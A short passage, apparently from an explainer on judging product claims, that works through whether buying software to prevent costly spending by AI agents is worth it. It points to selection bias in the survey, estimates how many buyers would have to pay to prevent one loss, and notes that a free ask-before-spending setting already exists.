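| Is there a cheaper remedy? | A free setting that makes agents ask before spending money |
| Has anyone without a stake checked? | No |

The 60% figure is of little use to a buyer, because people use agents to avoid approving every step. Only 1% of the businesses had a serious loss, and that may be too high because worried businesses are more likely to attend a seminar on the subject.

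If the product prevents 80% of serious losses, 125 businesses would have to buy it for a year, for a total of $2.5 million, to prevent one. That would be a bad bargain if a typical serious loss is $50,000, and worse if the free setting already prevents most of them. But the value varies widely between buyers. A bank whose agents move millions of dollars a day might reasonably buy the software, while a bakery that uses an agent to answer emails should not. A reporter could ask the company for the losses broken down by type of business, and ask someone with nothing to sell to repeat the survey on a random sample.
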